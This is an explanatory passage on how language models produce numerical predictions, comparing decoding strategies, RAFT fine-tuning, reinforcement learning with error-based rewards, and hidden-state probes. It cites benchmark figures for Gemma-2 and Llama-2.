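Even a perfect predictive distribution does not determine which single number a model should give. Suppose a model gives 100 a probability of 40%, and 200 and 210 a probability of 30% each. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, starts with 2, because 60% of the probability is on numbers that begin with 2. It then produces 200 or 210, although 100 is the most probable number. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step, can find 100.

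The best answer depends on how we measure errors:

| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Average distance | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (most probable) | 40% | 63 | 81 |
| 200 (median) | 30% | 43 | 63 |
| 163 (mean) | 0% | 50 | 52 |

In general, the most probable value is right most often, the median has the smallest average distance from the true value, and the mean has the smallest average squared error.

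A program can estimate the mean or median by having the model write many answers and combining them. The mean is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing 200,000, the mean rises from 163 to 363, but the median stays at 200. Song and Bahri reduced such errors by training a model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on every digit.

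### Training the average directly

Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, trained models so that the mean itself comes out right. Their method, RAFT, is for further training on a single task, such as predicting how many stars a review gives. The model doesn't write anything. The program reads the probabilities of a few chosen numerals $y$ and trains on

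$$\Big(y^* - \sum_y p(y)\,y\Big)^2$$

where $y^*$ is the correct value. This is the squared form of Number Token Loss without the cross-entropy.

They proved that the chosen numerals need to include only the smallest and largest possible values. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a model can express 3.7 by giving "1" a probability of 32.5% and "5" a probability of 67.5%. *RELISH (2026)* also reports good predictions with only a few numerals. But the probabilities no longer describe the likely ratings, since a model can get the mean right while giving most of its probability to ratings nobody would choose.

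The table shows typical errors for Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters. Each review category had 10,000 training examples.

| | Cross-entropy, greedy answer | Cross-entropy, mean | Separate real-valued output | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of wireless products | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Reviews of music | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

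If cross-entropy had taught the model good probabilities, using the mean of its predicted distribution should have brought it close to RAFT. This happened only for sentence similarity. For wireless products, the cross-entropy model's means were typically off by almost half a star, assuming RAFT's means were right. This is the best evidence here against relying on cross-entropy when a large model trains on limited data, although Song and Bahri's much smaller models did well with similar amounts.

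RAFT's advantage also depends on pretraining. When Lukasik and colleagues started training from random weights, RAFT's error on wireless products was 1.85, compared with 0.94 for the separate output.

### Rewarding the finished number

Reinforcement learning can take the whole number into account without a smooth approximation. In the method Chen and colleagues published in December 2025, a digit model first trains with cross-entropy. It then generates several complete numbers for each example, each rewarded with its negative squared error. In the better of two versions, training raises the probability of numbers that have a higher reward than the greedy answer and lowers the probability of those that have a lower one.

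On the 100 datasets, this reduced the typical error from 0.533 to 0.515 and raised $R^2$ from 0.637 to 0.651. The other version, which divides the rewards by how much they vary, did worse with decimal digits than using no reinforcement learning.

They also tested a pretrained model that predicts how much memory a program will use. Reinforcement learning improved the rank correlation between predicted and true values from 0.935 to 0.967, but raised $R^2$ only from 0.01 to 0.08. The model ranked programs well but predicted the actual amounts poorly.

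The training reduced the average entropy by more than half. When Chen and colleagues drew many answers and kept the one closest to the truth, the original model did better, because its answers covered a wider range. This loss of variety follows from the reward. In the example with 100, 200 and 210, different objectives would lead an ideal model to different predictions:

| Training objective | Ideal prediction |
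|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40% on 100, 30% on 200, 30% on 210 |
| RAFT | any probabilities with a mean of 163 |
| Reward based on squared error | 163 every time |
| Reward based on absolute error | 200 every time |

A model trained with either reward would give good single estimates, but its probabilities would no longer show how uncertain the number is.

### Reading the distribution without sampling

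Drawing dozens of answers is slow because each one takes several tokens. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether a probe could predict the result from the model's hidden states before it writes anything. They gave Llama-2-7B comma-separated series of numbers and took the hidden states of the last eight layers at the final comma. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude of the next number, and another predicts the number's value relative to that magnitude.

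The probe was trained using 100 answers sampled from the model for each series. It correctly predicted the order of magnitude of the mean, median and greedy answers more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, its typical error in predicting the model's mean answer was 0.08, compared with 0.19 when the average of the series was used as the prediction.

Other probes predicted quantiles, such as the value that 95% of the model's answers fall below. If $\hat q$ is the predicted quantile, $\tau$ its level and $y$ one of the model's answers, the training loss is

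$$\max\big(\tau(y-\hat q),\ (1-\tau)(\hat q-y)\big)$$

At the 95% level, the loss is 19 times as large when the predicted quantile is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. This pushes the quantile up until only 5% of the answers lie above it.

On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's answers. On real series such as passenger numbers, the result depended on the probe's training data:

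| Training data for the probe | Answers within the 90% range |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Different real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

These figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's answers, not whether those answers are correct. If the model is overconfident, as the models in *OpenEstimate* sometimes were, an accurate probe will reproduce ranges that are too narrow. In a separate test against the true next values, the probe's predictions were about as accurate as the mean of 20 to 25 sampled answers.

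The method needs access to the model's hidden states and a new probe for each model. Training a probe also takes many samples, so the probe saves time only if people use it often.

### Measurements, exact answers and labels

For a measurement such as a height or a temperature, a close answer is useful and the uncertainty often matters. Cross-entropy is a reasonable choice with plenty of data, and the squared form or the MMD loss can take numerical distance into account without changing the ideal probabilities. The median or mean of the predicted distribution then gives a single estimate. RAFT suits ratings on a short, fixed scale, and reinforcement learning suits tasks where only the final estimate matters.

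An answer to a calculation is wrong even if it is close, so the model should give its most probable complete number. The results on mathematics benchmarks favour Digit Entropy Loss and the MMD loss over Number Token Loss, especially for models with multi-digit tokens.

A loss that favours nearby values can only make a model worse at predicting labels such as postcodes and catalogue numbers, a limitation that Zuo and colleagues acknowledge.

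Ordinary text contains all three kinds of numeral, and these losses treat them all the same way. Zausinger and colleagues found that their loss did no harm on a reading test and concluded that there was no reason not to use it when training general language models. But numerals made up only 1.5% of the answer tokens in that test, so the test could hardly have shown whether the loss makes a model worse at remembering a postcode.
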